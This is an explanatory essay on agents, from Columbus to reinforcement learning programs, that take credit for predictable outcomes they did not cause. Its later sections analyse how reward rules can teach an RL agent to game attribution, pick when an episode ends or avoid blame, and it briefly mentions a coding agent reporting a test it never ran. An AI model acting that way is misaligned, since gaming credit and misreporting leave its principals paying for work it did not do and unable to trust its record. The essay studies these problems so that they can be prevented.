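# Agents that take credit for predicted outcomes they did not cause

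## What does it mean to take credit for something one did not cause?

People, organisations and computer programs often earn pay, praise or influence based on what happens after they act. These rewards work fairly well when the action causes the result. They go wrong when the agent (any person, firm, program or other thing that chooses actions) can predict the result. The agent can then act shortly before an event that would have happened anyway, and collect the reward as if it had caused the event. This problem occurs in medicine, advertising, public policy and machine learning, mostly under different names.

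Christopher Columbus took credit for the end of a lunar eclipse in Jamaica in 1504. He had beached his last two ships there the summer before, and his crew lived on food that the islanders traded for goods. After some months the islanders had all the goods they wanted and brought less food. Columbus knew from his astronomical tables that the moon would be eclipsed on the evening of 29 February. He summoned the local chiefs, told them that his God was angry at their neglect and would punish them with famine and disease, and asked them to watch the moon that night for a sign. The moon rose partly dark and grew darker. The islanders hurried to the ships with provisions and begged him to plead for them. He shut himself in his cabin until he knew the eclipse was about to end, then came out and announced that he had prayed and that God had forgiven them. The moon cleared, and the islanders kept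 bringing food until a ship rescued the Spaniards.

The story comes from the Spanish side, and in large part from Columbus's son, who was on the voyage and had reason to make his father look clever. It is easier to confirm that Columbus had the means to predict the eclipse. The astronomer de Grijs (2020), in *A (not so) brief history of lunar distances*, notes that Columbus owned a 1474 almanac by the German astronomer Regiomontanus, with predicted times of lunar eclipses for the next thirty years. Columbus himself named the tables of another astronomer, Abraham Zacuto, as his source. Whichever he used, the trick depended on the islanders not knowing that such books existed. By the Spanish account, they had seen eclipses before and took them for bad omens, but did not think anyone on earth could know of one in advance, so their conclusion was reasonable given what they believed.

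### Outcomes, baselines and credit

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has a notation for what the islanders got wrong. For any occasion on which an agent might act, write Y(1) for the outcome if the agent acts and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not. Statisticians call these the *potential outcomes*. Only one of them ever happens, so nobody can observe both. Y(0) is the *baseline outcome*, meaning what would have happened had the agent not acted, and the agent's *contribution* is the difference:

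Contribution = Y(1) − Y(0)

Statisticians also call this difference the treatment effect, and advertisers call it the lift. For the eclipse, let Y be 1 if the moon is bright again by midnight and 0 if it is not. Y(1) = 1 with the prayer and Y(0) = 1 without it, so Columbus's contribution was zero. The islanders saw Y(1) but could only guess at Y(0), which they took to be 0.

An *exogenous outcome* is one that the agent's actions do not influence, so Y(1) and Y(0) are always equal. The moon's motion is an almost pure example. Most outcomes that people pay for are only partly exogenous. For example, a patient recovers partly because of the surgery and partly because patients of that age and condition tend to recover. The baseline is the exogenous part, and the contribution is what the surgeon added or, if the operation did harm, took away.

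A *forecast* is an estimate of an outcome before it occurs, based on what the agent knows at the time. Given the facts X known beforehand, an agent may estimate either the average baseline among cases with those facts, E[Y(0) | X], or the average contribution among them, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Columbus could forecast the baseline from his tables, but not what prayer would contribute.

The *credit rule* determines how much reward, pay or praise the agent gets for an outcome. *Unearned credit* is whatever the agent receives beyond its contribution, with credit and contribution measured in the same units. If the rule credits the agent with the full value of every outcome that follows its action, the unearned credit equals the baseline. "Unearned" is an accounting term here, not an accusation, because an agent can receive such credit without seeking it.

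### Three conditions

An agent can use a forecast to get credit for an outcome it did not cause only if the outcome is predictable, the credit rule depends on whether an action came before the outcome, and the agent has some choice over when or on whom to act.

Rainmaking shows how taking credit for an outcome can depend on predicting it. *Praying for Rain* (Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan, 2023) models a religious leader who starts praying some number of days after the last rain and continues until it rains again. People compare how often it rains on days with and without prayer. In some climates, the chance of rain is the same on every day of a dry spell, so the two rates are equal whenever the leader starts, and no timing can persuade people who expect an answered prayer to bring more rain than usual. In other climates, the chance rises as a drought goes on. A leader who waits before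 praying then prays on days when rain is more likely, so the length of the drought serves as a forecast, whether or not the leader thinks of it as one.

During long droughts in the Spanish city of Murcia, the chance of rain falls to its lowest point after about two months and then roughly doubles. Using church and town council records for 1600 to 1836, Espín-Sánchez and his co-authors estimate that the predicted chance of notable rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if there had been a prayer in the previous month, after allowing for the month of the year. Prayer was therefore a useful predictor of rain, even though it had no effect on it. The rain record is patchy because the council wrote down only notable rains, but the council kept it separately from the church.

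The people in this model make their mistake about the credit rule even though they ask what happens without prayer. The days without prayer come early in dry spells, when rain is less likely, and the people use those days as the baseline for the late days too. They never see a late day without prayer, because the leader always prays by then. A comparison group therefore offers little protection unless it covers the same sort of occasion. A related problem arises when an evaluator subtracts an average baseline and the agent has *private information*, meaning it knows something about the baseline that the evaluator does not. The agent can then pick cases that would have turned out better than average anyway.

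An agent can gain unearned credit by choosing *whom* to act on, just as it can by choosing when to act. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) analyses an authority that judges hospitals by the average outcome of the patients they treat, as the New York health department did with its surgical death rates in the 1990s. In the paper's model, the hospital does best by treating only the patients with the highest expected outcome after treatment, E[Y(1) | X], and the outcome without treatment, Y(0), does not affect the decision. The resulting harm has no upper limit in the model, because the hospital may pass over very sick people whom surgery would help and operate on healthy people whom it harms. A hospital that must accept every patient, or a priest who prays for rain only on fixed feast days, will still receive some unearned credit, but neither can get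 more of it by predicting well.

### What it resembles

A gambler who wins at roulette is also rewarded by an outcome that owed nothing to skill.

 

Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019) discuss plain luck of this sort in *The fair reward problem*, arguing that rewarding raw outcomes where chance dominates encourages people to gamble. A gambler has no forecast, so over a thousand spins the record drifts back towards the average, and a patient evaluator will notice. This does not happen when an agent has a forecast, and a longer track record, the usual remedy for luck, only makes its claim to credit more convincing. Sornette and his co-authors treat luck as relative to the limits of an observer's model, so an event that looks like chance to the evaluator may be quite predictable to the agent. Luck also causes trouble in training AI systems to forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric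 Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may come true while a well-supported forecast fails, so rewarding outcomes alone may reinforce shortcuts.

False reports are different, because the agent claims work it never did, as when a coding agent reports a test it did not run. An evaluator can expose a false report by checking the log of actions, but the log will look correct for a well-timed action, because the agent did act at the recorded time. Columbus may have given an example of each with the same eclipse. He also claimed to have used it to measure his longitude, which navigators could express in hours, and put Jamaica 7 hours 15 minutes west of Cádiz. The true figure is 4 hours 44 minutes. De Grijs thinks Columbus may well have worked backwards from sailing distances, since the longest ones he recorded for the Atlantic crossing and within the Caribbean add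 up to 1,542½ leagues, which converts to precisely 7 hours 15 minutes. In 1992, the astronomer D. W. Olson instead attributed the error to a series of mistakes by Columbus.

Free-riding comes closer, since a team member who does nothing and takes a share of the bonus receives unearned credit by the definition above. But a colleague caused the result and loses some of the credit they deserve, and the free-rider usually needs only a place on the team, not a forecast or an action. Dividing the bonus according to each member's contribution would solve that problem. Dividing credit this way would not have helped the islanders, since nobody in Jamaica had caused the moon to clear. The two behaviors can overlap, as when someone uses a forecast to free-ride by joining a project the week before its expected success.

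*Opportunistic timing* means choosing when to act by where credit is likely to fall rather than by where the action helps. Legitimate timing is the hardest thing to distinguish from it, because both involve consulting a forecast and acting at the right moment. Suppose a clinic pays callers for each patient who keeps an appointment after a reminder call. One caller predicts which patients are certain to come and rings them. Another rings patients who are likely to forget but would come if reminded. Only the second caller improves attendance, but that caller will probably have the lower success rate, since some forgetful patients will stay at home anyway. The first caller looks for patients with a high Y(1), while the second looks for patients with a large gap between Y(1) and Y(0).

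Research on machine learning draws a similar distinction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys work on people who adapt to an algorithm that judges them, and contrasts a student who changes schools to get a better class ranking with one who studies harder. Some models in that literature separate features that affect a person's qualifications from features that only correlate with them, and count changes to the correlated features as gaming. Acting just before a good outcome is a correlated feature if the action doesn't affect the outcome. Podimata lists distinguishing gaming from improvement among the field's main challenges. Timing makes this harder because the same action, such as a phone call, can be either one, depending on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes.

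### Intent is not required

Columbus knew what he was doing, but the leaders in the rainmaking model do not. Each starts with a random waiting time before prayer, and a challenger replaces the incumbent if the challenger's waiting time wins more support. No leader has to know how the chance of rain changes during a drought. Yet in simulations the surviving waiting times cluster around the most persuasive one, more closely after fifty generations than after ten. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues add that a version with calculating leaders would give similar results, and that they could not tell the two versions apart with their data. So suspiciously good timing is poor evidence that a leader planned to deceive, but timing can also mislead people without such a plan.

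The same goes for software. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that brought more reward. If acting just before foreseeable events has brought high reward, the program can come to do it more often, without any concept of causation or honesty. Any kind of optimizer can arrive at this behaviour in the same way.

### Who studies it

No single discipline covers the whole problem, but several study parts of it:

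- Causal inference develops ways to estimate Y(0) from data, given that nobody can observe it for a case in which the agent acted.
- Contract theory, a branch of economics, asks how a principal (the party that pays) should reward an agent who knows things that the principal does not.
- Reinforcement learning researchers work on credit assignment, the question of which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward.
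- Work on strategic classification examines how people change their behaviour or their data to suit an algorithm that scores them.
- Research on performative prediction deals with predictions that change the outcomes they predict.
- Advertising researchers try to separate the sales that an advertisement caused from those that would have happened without it.
- Social scientists who study accountability have long described "creaming", in which a school or hospital selects the cases that will flatter its figures.

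## How does a forecast turn into unearned credit?

Suppose an online shop pays an agent to send purchase reminders to a regular customer. The agent may send ten reminders over 100 days, at most one a day, and the shop credits it with every purchase the customer makes on a day with a reminder. On ten "busy" days, perhaps because the customer has just been paid, the probability of a purchase without a reminder is 0.60. On the other 90 days, which are "quiet", it is 0.05. A reminder raises the probability by 0.02 on a busy day and by 0.10 on a quiet day. The agent can tell in advance which days will be busy, but the shop cannot.

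| Where the ten reminders go | Expected credit | Expected contribution | Expected unearned credit | Shop's expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on busy days | 6.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| All on quiet days | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| On days picked at random | 1.97 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 11.42 |

On a busy day, a purchase follows the reminder with probability 0.62, so ten reminders earn 6.2 credits, but the customer would have made six of those purchases anyway. An agent that sends reminders on busy days instead of quiet ones earns about four times the credit while causing a fifth as many purchases.

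The shop is unlikely to notice this from its sales. If the days are independent, the 100-day total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.6 purchases, which easily hides the 0.8 purchases the shop loses when the reminders go to busy days. The gap in credit, 6.2 against 1.5, is large enough to show up in most 100-day periods. So the less useful agent looks better in the figures the shop can see.

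The limit of ten reminders also matters. If the agent could send one every day at no cost, it would earn 19.7 credits and add 9.2 purchases, the most it can. The shop would still overpay, but the forecast would not help the agent. Choosing badly becomes profitable when actions are scarce or costly, or when the shop pays for the average result per reminder, because quiet days would then lower the average.

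### Two ways to rank the same days

For an occasion with known facts x, the expected credit splits into two parts:

E[Y(1) | x] = E[Y(0) | x] + E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

The last term is the expected contribution, so the baseline, E[Y(0) | x], is the expected unearned credit on each occasion. An agent with a fixed number of actions gets the most credit by ranking occasions by E[Y(1) | x] and acting on the highest. To do the most good, it would rank them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]. If the shop could estimate the baseline well and subtract it from the reward, the two rankings would be the same.

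In the example, a reminder contributes 0.08 more on a quiet day than on a busy day, but the baseline chance of a purchase is 0.55 higher on the busy day. The credit ranking adds baseline and contribution together, so the busy day ranks higher by 0.47. An agent seeking credit would send a reminder on the quiet day only if it raised the chance of a purchase that day by more than 0.57.

Wang and colleagues tested their model of hospital incentives on the records of 300 horses with colic, some of which had surgery. They fitted a statistical model to the records and worked out which horses a vet would operate on if judged by the average survival of treated horses. The vet would operate on about 19 per cent of the horses and save essentially none of them, because those horses would have lived without surgery. According to the same statistical model, surgery would have helped 62 horses, though the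 data could not confirm its estimates clinically.

### When the rankings agree

The two rankings always agree if every occasion has the same baseline, or if contributions grow with baselines. Whether contributions grow with baselines depends on how the action works. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2022) models a person who acts once an underlying inclination, part of it random, passes a threshold. A treatment raises everyone's inclination by the same amount. The paper compares this to pushing someone into a swimming pool. A light push does nothing to a person far from the edge, and it is wasted on one who is about to jump. The contribution is therefore largest for people in between, at a baseline somewhat below 50 per cent, and that baseline is lower for stronger treatments.

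An equal push leaves everyone in the same order, so the credit ranking in this model runs from the highest baseline to the lowest. That is the best order for doing good when outcomes are rare and everyone is below the peak, but the worst when outcomes are common and everyone is above it. In a simulated population with baselines from 10 to 80 per cent and a peak at about 44 per cent, choosing the highest baselines first achieved a quarter of the gain over random choice that a perfect ranking would have achieved, averaged over all possible numbers of people treated.

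The reminder example does not fit the equal-push model. A push that raises the chance of a purchase from 0.05 to 0.15 multiplies the odds by about 3.4. On a busy day, the same push would raise the chance from 0.60 to 0.83, a contribution of 0.23 rather than 0.10, so an agent seeking credit would also be sending its reminders on the days when they contribute more. The example assumes that a reminder gives a much weaker push on busy days, perhaps because the customer is already thinking about shopping and has some other reason for not buying.

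A field experiment at the City University of New York shows that the two rankings can come close in practice. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses data on more than 53,000 community college students, a random selection of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37 to 43 per cent. The paper also estimates what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half the students. Choosing those least likely to file unaided, who might seem to need the reminder most, would have kept less than a third of the gain, compared with about half for a random choice. Choosing those most likely to file unaided would have done well, and starting with students in the middle would have done best, keeping about three quarters of the gain.

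An agent paid for each renewal after a reminder would have picked roughly the students most likely to file. It would have collected a lot of unearned credit but also done a fairly good job. Athey and colleagues think this was because a mild reminder works best on students who are already close to filing, though they stress that the baselines alone could not have shown this. By contrast, *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) looked at five datasets and found that choosing people by their estimated treatment effect did at least as much total good as choosing those at highest baseline risk, and usually more, even when the effect estimates were quite badly biased. Choosing people at high risk is meant to help those worst off rather than to gain credit, but the result again shows that a baseline is an unreliable guide to contribution.

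### What a sharper forecast adds

Suppose the agent's forecast is less than perfect. It picks out 20 days that include all ten busy ones, but cannot tell them apart. If the agent spreads its reminders at random over those 20 days, about five will fall on busy days. Its expected credit is then 3.85 and its contribution 0.60, leaving 3.25 unearned. With no forecast at all the unearned credit was 1.05, and with a perfect one it was 6.0. More generally, if a share q of the ten reminders falls on busy days:

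Expected credit = 1.5 + 4.7q

Expected contribution = 1.0 − 0.8q

Expected unearned credit = 0.5 + 5.5q

A better forecast lets the agent raise q. Each increase adds to the credit and reduces the contribution, so unearned credit grows faster than credit does. This rests on a result by the statistician David Blackwell, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues also use, that better information spreads expected values further apart. Every day has an expected value of 0.197 without a forecast, but a perfect forecast separates the days into groups at 0.62 and 0.15, so the agent can send all its reminders on days in the top group. Better information can't lower the credit an agent can expect, because the agent can ignore it. But where the rankings agree, the contribution rises too, so a good forecast also benefits the shop.

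An agent trying to be useful would gain much less from the same forecast than an agent seeking credit. Knowing exactly which days are busy would raise the useful agent's contribution from 0.92 to 1.0 purchases, a gain of 0.08. The credit-seeking agent would gain 4.23 credits, so it has a much stronger reason to invest in forecasting.

Baselines are also easier to forecast than contributions. In one illustration, Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the same push to two people with baselines of 20 and 10 per cent, and their contributions differ by only 3.7 percentage points. If every estimate has a typical error of 3 points, the estimated contributions put the two people in the wrong order 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the estimated baselines. An agent can also learn the credit ranking from its own record, because it sees what follows each of its actions. To learn the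 contribution ranking, it needs to know what happens on similar occasions when it does nothing.

### Acting at a low point

The reminder agent acts when things are about to go well. An agent can gain just as much unearned credit by acting when things have just gone badly, if they tend to recover.

Consider a series of readings with a mean of 100 and an autocorrelation (the correlation between each reading and the next) of 0.5. It could be a patient's symptom score or a shop's weekly sales. On average, each reading is half as far from 100 as the one before:

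Expected next reading = 100 + 0.5 × (current reading − 100)

After a reading of 80, the next three readings average 90, 95 and 97.5, respectively, without any intervention. An agent that applies a useless remedy at 80 and takes credit for the improvement in the next reading therefore gets 10 points of unearned credit on average. Even a harmful remedy that lowers the next reading by 4 points would appear to produce an average gain of 6. The useless remedy would appear to cause an average fall of 10 if applied at 120, so an agent can improve its record by waiting for low readings.

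Statisticians call this tendency to return to the average *regression to the mean*. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century, after noticing that tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that it occurs whenever two paired measurements are imperfectly correlated, so students with extremely high midterm marks will, on average, get less extreme marks in the final. *Ignoring regression to the mean leads to unsupported conclusion about obesity* points out that it happens even without measurement error, which people sometimes blame for it. Even if the reading of 80 in the series were perfectly accurate, the next one would still average 90.

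Patients often go to the doctor when their symptoms are at their worst, so almost any treatment they receive, even one that does nothing, will seem to be followed by recovery, as *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* notes.

An American health programme shows how large the effect can be. The Camden Coalition, in New Jersey, sent nurses, social workers and health workers to visit patients who had been in hospital repeatedly. It enrolled people during a hospital stay, and only if they had had at least one other stay in the previous six months. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 eligible patients to the programme or to usual care. Patients in the programme were 38 percentage points less likely to be admitted to hospital in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. But 62.3 per cent of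 them returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 61.7 per cent of the patients who got usual care. The trial could not rule out a real reduction of up to 6 points, but even that would be only a small part of the 38.

The Coalition helped plan the trial that produced this result, and it was not seeking credit. Its programme was designed to intervene at a low point. Finkelstein says in MIT News' *In health care, does “hotspotting” make patients better?* that health care interventions do this almost by definition, because unusually poor health or high cost is the reason for intervening.

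### Choosing when the measurement starts or stops

An agent that cannot choose when to act may still be able to choose the baseline others use to measure its results. In the series above, the reading *before* an 80 also averages 90, if the readings follow a normal distribution. A useless remedy therefore seems to add 10 points when measured from the 80, but nothing when measured from the reading before it. The Camden figures depended even more on the baseline. When Finkelstein and colleagues compared the six months after enrolment with a period 12 to 18 months before it, the 38-point fall in the probability of admission became a 29-point rise. The patients and the programme were the same, and both results were far from the difference of less than one point between the randomised groups.

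In executive pay, the starting point is worth money. A stock option lets its holder buy shares later at a price usually set on the day of the award, so an executive gains most from an award made just before the share price rises. In *Good Timing*, Yermack (1997) studied 620 awards to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994 and found that they tended to come shortly before good company news. Yermack's 1995 working paper found signs that companies also delayed awards until bad news was out. Executives often know about such news before the market does, which gives them strong private information.

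Unearned credit may not require a forecast. *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* found that share returns were unusually low before unscheduled awards and unusually high afterwards, even for the part of the returns that came from movements in the whole market. Executives are unlikely to be able to predict the whole market, so the study concludes that someone probably chose some of the award dates after the prices were known, which is closer to a false report than to good timing. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC, call awards made just before market-moving news "spring-loaded" and say that companies must take the unreleased news into account when they measure how much they are paying.

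When the measurement ends also matters. An *attribution window* is the period after an action in which a rule credits outcomes to it. In the reminder example, it is one day. If the shop extended it to a week, a reminder followed by six more quiet days would receive 0.45 credits instead of 0.15, for the same contribution of 0.10. An agent seeking credit would then send the reminder on a quiet day just before a busy one, because it would receive a full credit, compared with 0.92 for sending it on the busy day if quiet days follow. The longer window improves the agent's behaviour here, since the reminder now goes out on a day when it does more good, but 0.90 of that credit is unearned.

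Some agents can keep acting until the outcome arrives, which leaves no failure on their record, however long it takes. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues describe a round of prayers in the Murcia records that began on 28 January 1782 with three days of masses for the souls in purgatory. No rain came. In early February the church held a public procession and seven masses to the Virgin of Fuensanta, and on 13 February it rained. The church thanked the Virgin with another mass and procession. In doing so, it also followed *last-touch attribution*, a rule that gives all the credit to the last recorded action before the outcome.

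### Staying inactive to avoid blame

Many credit rules also punish failure, which gives an agent a reason to do nothing when it expects a bad outcome. Suppose the shop deducts one credit for every reminder that does not lead to a purchase that day. A reminder on a busy day then earns 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 credits on average, and one on a quiet day loses 0.70. In a month with no busy days, the agent will send nothing, although each reminder would have added 0.10 purchases. In general, if a success earns one credit and a failure loses c, the agent will act only when the chance of success is above c/(1 + c), regardless of how much its action would raise that chance.

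An operation that raises a patient's chance of survival from 10 to 40 per cent does a great deal of good, but three out of five such patients will still die, and their deaths will count against the surgeon. A 2003 study by David Dranove and others, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that publishing death rates in New York led to much worse outcomes for severely ill patients.

Avoiding blame in this way is harder to detect than taking unearned credit, because there is no action to examine. Even a randomised holdout, which withholds some of an agent's chosen actions at random to see what happens without them, would not detect it, because the agent never chose to act.

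## When does reinforcement learning teach an agent to do this?

If the shop's reminder agent is a reinforcement learning program, whether it learns to send reminders on busy days depends on the rule that turns purchases into reward. Learning programs also make mistakes about which of their actions earned a reward, but under some rules, even a program that always finds the behaviour with the highest reward would learn to take credit for events it does not cause.

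### States, values and advantages

Researchers usually describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For the reminder agent, the state includes the kind of day, the number of reminders left and the number of days left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends including the remaining time in the state whenever an episode (one run of the task) has a fixed length.

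Three quantities describe how well a policy π does:

- The value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards.
- The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

*Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (Maggiar, 2026) uses the advantage to calculate what it costs a retailer to order more or fewer units of a product than its policy recommends. The reminder agent can use it the same way. Suppose the shop charges the agent 0.05 credits per reminder, and the agent has ten reminders left and ten busy days ahead. Saving them all for busy days earns 10 × (0.62 − 0.05) = 5.70 credits. Sending one today, on a quiet day, earns 0.10 now and leaves nine for busy days, totaling 5.23. The advantage of sending today is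 −0.47, so the agent waits.

### A reward that no policy can change

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into an endogenous part e, which the agent's actions may affect, and an exogenous part x, which they do not:

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | e, x, a)

Here e′ and x′ are the values at the next step. The action a does not appear in the first factor, so x follows the same course, on average, whatever the agent does. The paper then assumes that the reward is a sum of an exogenous reward, which depends only on x, and an endogenous reward, which may depend on everything:

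r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a)

Under these two assumptions, the highest value the agent can achieve with h steps to go also splits in two. Write m_exo and m_end for the average rewards, and γ for a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less:

V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

V_exo(x; h) = m_exo(x) + γ E[V_exo(x′; h − 1)]

V_end(e, x; h) = max over a of { m_end(e, x, a) + γ E[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)] }

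These are *Bellman equations*, which express the value of a state in terms of the value of the next one. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, when no reward remains and both values are zero. Suppose the split holds with h − 1 steps to go. With h steps to go, the agent picks the action that maximises the sum of the two current rewards and the two values at the next step. The exogenous reward and the exogenous value are the same for every action, so they can be moved outside the maximisation, leaving the terms in the third equation.

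Any policy optimal for the endogenous part is also optimal for the whole process. No policy can alter the course of x, so every policy collects the same expected exogenous reward. A policy's expected total is therefore its expected endogenous reward plus a constant that is the same for every policy, and this constant does not change which policy has the highest total.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, we can always add the difference in some "potential" between one state and the next to a reward without changing the optimal policy. Any other addition may change it unless we know more about the process. In an exogenous-state process, we also know that the agent has no influence over x.

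Now let the shop pay the agent for every purchase, whether or not it sent a reminder that day. Let a be 1 if the agent sends a reminder and 0 if it waits. The expected reward on a day with known facts x is

E[Y(0) | x] + a × (E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] − 0.05)

The first term is the baseline, an exogenous reward, and the second is the contribution minus the cost. A perfect learner cannot affect the first term, so it maximises only the second. A reward given whenever an event happens therefore gives the agent no reason to target the event. If the islanders in Jamaica had brought food after every eclipse, whether or not Columbus prayed, he would have had no reason to pray. The reminder agent still gets unearned credit under this rule, about 10.5 purchases' worth over the 100 days, but it cannot increase that credit by forecasting.

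Dietterich and his co-authors became interested in the problem through mobile phone networks. A controller adjusts the signal level at which a phone may switch to another frequency band, and its reward falls as the share of users with low bandwidth rises. That share depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, which the controller does not influence. The researchers built a simulator from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. They estimated this exogenous part of the reward by regression, subtracted it, and trained a standard algorithm, Q-learning, on the remainder. It settled on its final policy after 165 steps. Trained on the full reward, the same algorithm had made only 73 per cent of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest. The exogenous reward slowed learning, but both versions eventually performed about equally well.

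### Payment only after an action

An attribution rule pays for a purchase only if the agent sent a reminder that day. The expected reward becomes

a × (E[Y(0) | x] + E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] − 0.05)

The baseline is now inside the bracket, where the action multiplies it. The agent's choice to act or wait determines whether it collects the baseline, even though that choice has no effect on the baseline itself. The table gives the expected reward for one day under each rule, with no limit on the number of reminders.

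| Payment rule | Day | Send | Wait | What a reminder is worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All purchases | Busy | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| All purchases | Quiet | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Attribution | Busy | 0.57 | 0 | +0.57 |
| Attribution | Quiet | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

Sending a reminder brings the same reward under both rules. The rules differ in the "Wait" column because attribution removes the reward for purchases that happen without the agent. On a busy day, this gives sending a reminder the highest reward, even though the reminder isn't worth its cost.

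If reminders cost 0.20 each, an agent rewarded by attribution would send them only on busy days, for a gain of 0.42 each. But no reminder adds more than 0.10 purchases, so the shop would do best to send none.

The lemma about optimal policies still holds here, but it no longer protects the shop. Its definition allows the endogenous reward to depend on x as well as on the action, so the whole attribution payment counts as endogenous and no part of it can be treated as a constant.

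For the same reason, the regression that helped the phone network would not help the shop. Suppose the agent sends reminders on a random half of days while the shop collects data. The average reward on a busy day is then 0.285. If the shop subtracts that from the reward on every busy day, sending earns 0.285 and waiting earns −0.285, so sending still earns 0.57 more than waiting. To remove the incentive, the shop would have to subtract the baseline only on days with a reminder.

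Some models of exogenous processes rule the problem out by assumption. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) studies a process in which the exogenous part affects neither the reward nor the rest of the state. Its example is someone walking along a forest trail while birds fly overhead. The birds' movements follow patterns over time but are irrelevant to the walker, so a good algorithm should learn to ignore them. If someone paid the walker for every flock that passed within a minute of the walker waving, the birds would affect the reward and the model would no longer apply.

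An analysis that looks only for attempts to influence the event would also miss this incentive. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method against multi-step reward hacking and relies on a criterion from earlier work by Everitt and others. The criterion uses a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. No arrow leads from the reminder to whether the day is busy, so the agent has no incentive to make the day busy or quiet and only needs to know which it is. MONA's method makes the agent optimise for the present step and relies on an overseer's approval to account for later consequences. This would stop the reminder agent from saving reminders for later busy days, since it would take the 0.10 on offer today. But the credit arrives on the same day as the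 reminder, so the agent would still gain 0.57 from a reminder on a busy day, far more than the reminder contributes.

### When good timing is the job

A reward that multiplies an action by an exogenous event is sometimes correct. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) gives the example of a small investor whose trades do not move the share price. The investor's profit is the number of shares held multiplied by the change in price, so buying just before a rise is profitable even though the investor did not cause the rise. Another example in the paper is a reservoir whose operator controls how much water to release but not how much flows in. Releasing water before a storm does not affect the rain but may prevent an overflow.

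In these cases, the product appears in both the agent's reward and the outcome the principal cares about. If Y is the value of the portfolio, Y(1) − Y(0) is the profit from the trade, and the investor's client is richer by that amount. In the shop's case, attribution creates the product only in the agent's payment. The shop's sales don't contain it, because a purchase on a busy day is worth the same to the shop with or without a reminder.

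So the test is whether the difference in reward between acting and not acting equals the difference the action makes to the principal. One cannot find the problem just by checking whether the reward depends on an exogenous event, or whether the policy uses a forecast. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) lets the reward depend jointly on the state, the action and an exogenous input. So do most models of stock control, in which the retailer wants the agent to order before demand rises.

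### Choosing which results count

Rewarding an agent for every purchase gives it no reason to seek out busy days unless it can choose which days count. Suppose the shop scores the agent by average purchases per campaign day, minus costs, and lets it decide each morning whether to include that day in the campaign. An agent that includes only the ten busy days and sends no reminders scores 0.60. An agent that includes all 100 days and sends a reminder on each of the 90 quiet ones causes nine additional purchases but scores only 0.15.

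The declaration now has the same effect as the reminder had under attribution, because it multiplies the baseline by something the agent chooses. This example depends on the shop taking an average. If the shop instead added up purchases over the declared days, leaving out a day could only reduce the agent's credit, so the agent would declare every day.

A bonus for reaching a target can have a similar effect, even when every purchase counts. The proof of the lemma adds up expected rewards, so it fails when the payment depends on whether the total passes a threshold. A reminder is then worth most to the agent in months when baseline sales would fall just short of the target, and nothing in months when they would pass it by a wide margin, though the reminder may do equal good in both.

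### Choosing when an episode ends

The lemma also requires every policy to collect exogenous rewards for the same number of steps. This requirement fails if the agent can end the episode, because it can then avoid stretches of low exogenous reward.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a very simple case. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. It does best by continuing to the time limit in the version where every step earns +1, and by ending the episode as soon as it can in the version where every step earns −1. If the episode length were fixed, all policies would earn the same total within each version.

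A forecast makes this choice more valuable. Suppose the shop subtracts a target of 0.20 from each day's purchases and adds up the results until the agent closes the campaign. A busy day without a reminder then scores +0.40 on average and a quiet day −0.15. If the ten busy days come first, an agent that sends no reminders scores 4.0 by closing the campaign after the tenth day and −9.5 by leaving it open for all 100 days, although the customer buys just as much in both cases.

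*Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. In a *termination*, the task itself is over, usually through success or failure, and no further reward is available. In a *truncation*, a time limit ends the episode. The agent can't use a truncation at a fixed time to avoid anything, because it comes at the same point under every policy. The problem arises when the agent's own action triggers a termination and the exogenous process continues but no longer counts toward the reward. If the shop kept adding up the daily differences until day 100, the agent would gain nothing by closing the campaign early.

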